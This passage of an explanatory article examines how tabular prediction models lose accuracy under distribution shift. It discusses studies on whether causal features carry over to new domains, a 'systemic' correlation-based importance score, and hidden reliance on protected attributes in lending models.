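The method also requires the analyst to know the causal graph, have data on every variable in it, and use new cases that stay within the range of the old ones. Without the graph, the answer is ambiguous. Suppose the average severity of a disease and the average score on a symptom both rise by the same amount. The symptom may have risen because the disease did, or the reverse. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the model's loss rises equally in both cases, but a different variable is responsible in each.

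In another trial, with images of tissue from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images and little to changes in the relation between image and diagnosis. The census and traffic data showed the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that such differences arise because an image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, while a table often leaves out something important.

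### Whether causal features carry over better

Knowledge of causes might show which relations will last if old data can't. For example, an illness can raise blood pressure, but new blood pressure drugs could weaken this link without affecting what causes the illness. A model that predicts the illness only from its causes would then keep working. In theory, if the table includes all the direct causes and their relation to the outcome stays the same, a model based on them has the smallest possible worst-case error when the features can change by any amount.

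But preparing for the worst case has a price. Suppose that $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, with

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + u,$$

where $X_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $u$ are independent and have variance 1. The best model that uses only $X_1$ has a squared error of 1. The best model with both features is $(X_1+X_2)/2$, with an error of 0.5. If every value of $X_2$ rises by $d$ while $Y$ stays the same, the second model's error becomes $0.5 + 0.25d^2$. It is still the better model until $d$ reaches 1.41, or about 0.8 standard deviations of $X_2$.

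In the model with both features, $X_2$ has a permutation importance of 1.5 and $X_1$ has 0.5. The ranking correctly indicates that a large change in $X_2$ would greatly reduce the model's accuracy. Removing $X_2$ for that reason would still be a mistake if the change turned out to be small.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they chose a set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a larger set of features that plausibly do. For predicting diabetes, for example, they classed only four of the 25 features as clearly causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. They trained models on each set and on all the features, then tested them in a new domain, such as people of a different race.

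Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains in every task, allowing for sampling error. In seven tasks they lost significantly less accuracy between domains than the models with only causal features, and they lost more only when predicting hospital deaths. Adding features that are effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in diabetes, improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks where the researchers had identified any.

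In seven tasks, the causal models mostly predicted the most common class for everybody. This gave them the smallest loss of accuracy between domains when predicting hospital deaths. A model that always gives the same answer is useless, but faults in its inputs can't change its output, and every feature has an importance of zero by both kinds of score.

Nastl and Hardt found one feature whose removal improved models' performance in a new domain. The task was to predict whether students answer questions correctly, and the feature was the skill tested, such as rounding. This result is surprising because the skill clearly affects the outcome, and Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for it.

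Nastl and Hardt offer an explanation for their main result. If the new population contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best classifier in the old population is also the best in the new one, so a model that comes close to it will carry over well. This explanation covers only changes in the features, whereas Liu and colleagues found that most large losses of accuracy on tabular data come from changes in how the outcome depends on the features. A better explanation for those cases may be that causal models are vulnerable too, because they can lack an important cause and because causal effects vary between places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

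In a June 2026 follow-up, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues study linear models when the analyst has some outcomes from the new population. They assume that causal knowledge narrows the choice to a few sets of features that may have kept their relation to the outcome. In their skin cancer example, two causes are safe to use and one symptom is known to differ between populations with different skin tones. A second symptom may also differ. Including it would improve the predictions if it is stable and harm them if it isn't.

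Let $\Delta$ be the gap in squared error between the best candidate and the others in the new population. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with enough old data and limited changes in the features, the number of new outcomes needed to match the best candidate is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, so halving the gap doubles the number needed. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases may require a number proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, which quadruples when the gap is halved.

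They also prove that no method can reliably do better than $1/\Delta$, even with unlimited old data. A lender therefore can't replace outcomes from the new market with a larger archive of old loans. Causal knowledge helps most after large changes, because these create large gaps between the candidates.

### Passing a shock on to correlated features

Features often change together, while most importance scores scramble them one at a time. Dorador therefore extends his output-based score, which shifts the ranks of one feature and records how far the predictions move, to a "systemic" version meant for stress tests. When feature $j$ changes from $x_j$ to $x_j'$, every other feature $k$ changes too:

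$$x_k' = x_k + \mathrm{cor}(x_k, x_j)\,(x_j' - x_j).$$

The method ignores correlations that could easily arise by chance between independent features. It then averages the changes in the predictions and scales the scores so that they add up to 100%. A feature's indirect importance is its systemic score minus its ordinary, direct score.

As written, the formula makes sense only if all features are on the same scale. Suppose income and age have a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of £20,000 and 10 years. A £20,000 rise in income should come with a rise of 5 years in age, but the formula adds 10,000 years. Measuring both features in standard deviations solves this.

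For a linear model with standardised features, the squared version of the score turns out to be a familiar quantity. If the model has weights $c_k$ and every correlation counts, a change of one unit in $x_j$ moves the output by

$$\sum_k c_k\,\mathrm{cor}(x_k, x_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f).$$

The unscaled systemic score is therefore proportional to the squared covariance between the feature and the output. If the features are also jointly normal, this gives the first-order Sobol index. In the earlier example of $2X_1+2X_2+X_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, the first-order indices were 89%, 89% and 6%. Scaling these to add up to 100% gives systemic scores of about 48%, 48% and 3%.

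### Hidden reliance on protected attributes

Dorador uses two case studies to examine whether a model relies on a protected attribute through other features. In the first, models predict the debt-to-income ratio of 2,380 mortgage applicants in Boston. In the second, they classify 1,000 German borrowers as high or low risk. In both, he compares a model that uses all the features with one that leaves out the protected attribute. The scores below use squared changes in the prediction.

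| Model | Direct | Indirect | Systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, Black applicant, attribute included | 0.03% | 1.43% | 1.46% |
| Boston, Black applicant, attribute left out | 0% | 1.11% | 1.11% |
| Germany, sex and marital status, attribute included | 3.10% | −1.73% | 1.37% |
| Germany, sex and marital status, attribute left out | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Dorador concludes that the second Boston model still relies on race through correlated features, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The systemic score rises from 1.11% to 4.19% when it is calculated with absolute instead of squared changes. He finds no meaningful reliance in the German model without the attribute.

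The covariance formula suggests a narrower reading of the Boston result. A model that ignores race gets a positive score if its predictions are correlated with race. This matters for fairness, because applicants of different races may receive different predictions on average. But changing an applicant's recorded race would not change the prediction, so the score does not show that the model is vulnerable to errors in that column. It also can't show whether the correlated features substitute for race or have their own connection with debt. An auditor could detect the same pattern more simply by comparing the average predictions for the two groups.

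A feature's indirect score can be negative even if its own effect hasn't shrunk. In the example with three features, $X_3$ is independent of the others, so passing on the shock doesn't change its effect. Its share still falls from 11% to 3% because the other two scores grow, so its indirect importance is about −8 points. The −1.73% in the German data may likewise reflect larger effects from other features.

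### Whether real shocks follow correlations

How a shock spreads depends on its cause, which a correlation doesn't reveal. If two neighbouring thermometers have a correlation of 0.9, the systemic formula passes on 90% of a change in one reading to the other, whatever the cause. In a heatwave, however, both readings rise by about the same amount, while a fault in one thermometer leaves the other's reading unchanged.

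Correlations also don't show which variable affects the other. Losing a job lowers a person's income, for example, but losing overtime pay doesn't make anyone unemployed. A correlation across applicants describes how people differ, which may not match how one person changes. If older applicants earn more, the formula treats a general fall in wages as if it also made everyone younger.

The score can even understate how much a false entry would change the output. In the model $f = X_1 - X_2$, with a correlation of 0.9, the formula raises $X_2$ by 0.9 when $X_1$ rises by one unit, so the output moves by only 0.1. If $X_1$ were falsely entered one unit too high, $X_2$ would stay the same and the output would move by the full unit. Dorador acknowledges that systemic importance reflects the model's behaviour and not causal structure, and offers it as a first approximation. A lender concerned about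 a particular threat can do better by writing down which entries would change, and by how much, then running the model on those values. For a recession, records from an earlier one are a better guide to these amounts than correlations from a normal year.

Such a test measures how much the predictions would change, but estimating their accuracy would require an assumption about who would default.

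### What the records can settle

With data from before and after a change, researchers can measure how much accuracy a model lost and for whom. If the populations overlap enough, they can also separate a change in the recorded features from a change in how those features relate to the outcome. None of these studies ranked features by importance before a change and compared the ranking with each feature's share of the later loss. A researcher could do this with the census data by ranking the features of a model trained on Californian data, applying the model in every other state, and checking how often the highest-ranked features accounted for the loss.

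A lender sees repayments only from the people it approves. If it tightens its approval rules, the relation between income and default can change among its customers even though nothing has changed among applicants.

Fraud can also look like a real change in how a feature relates to default. Suppose applicants learn that long employment improves their score and start to overstate their years in the job. Applicants with ten years on record will then default more often than before, just as they would if long employment had become less protective. The recorded features and outcomes may be the same in both cases, so no importance score or attribution method can distinguish them. The lender has to check a sample of the entries with employers to find out which has happened.
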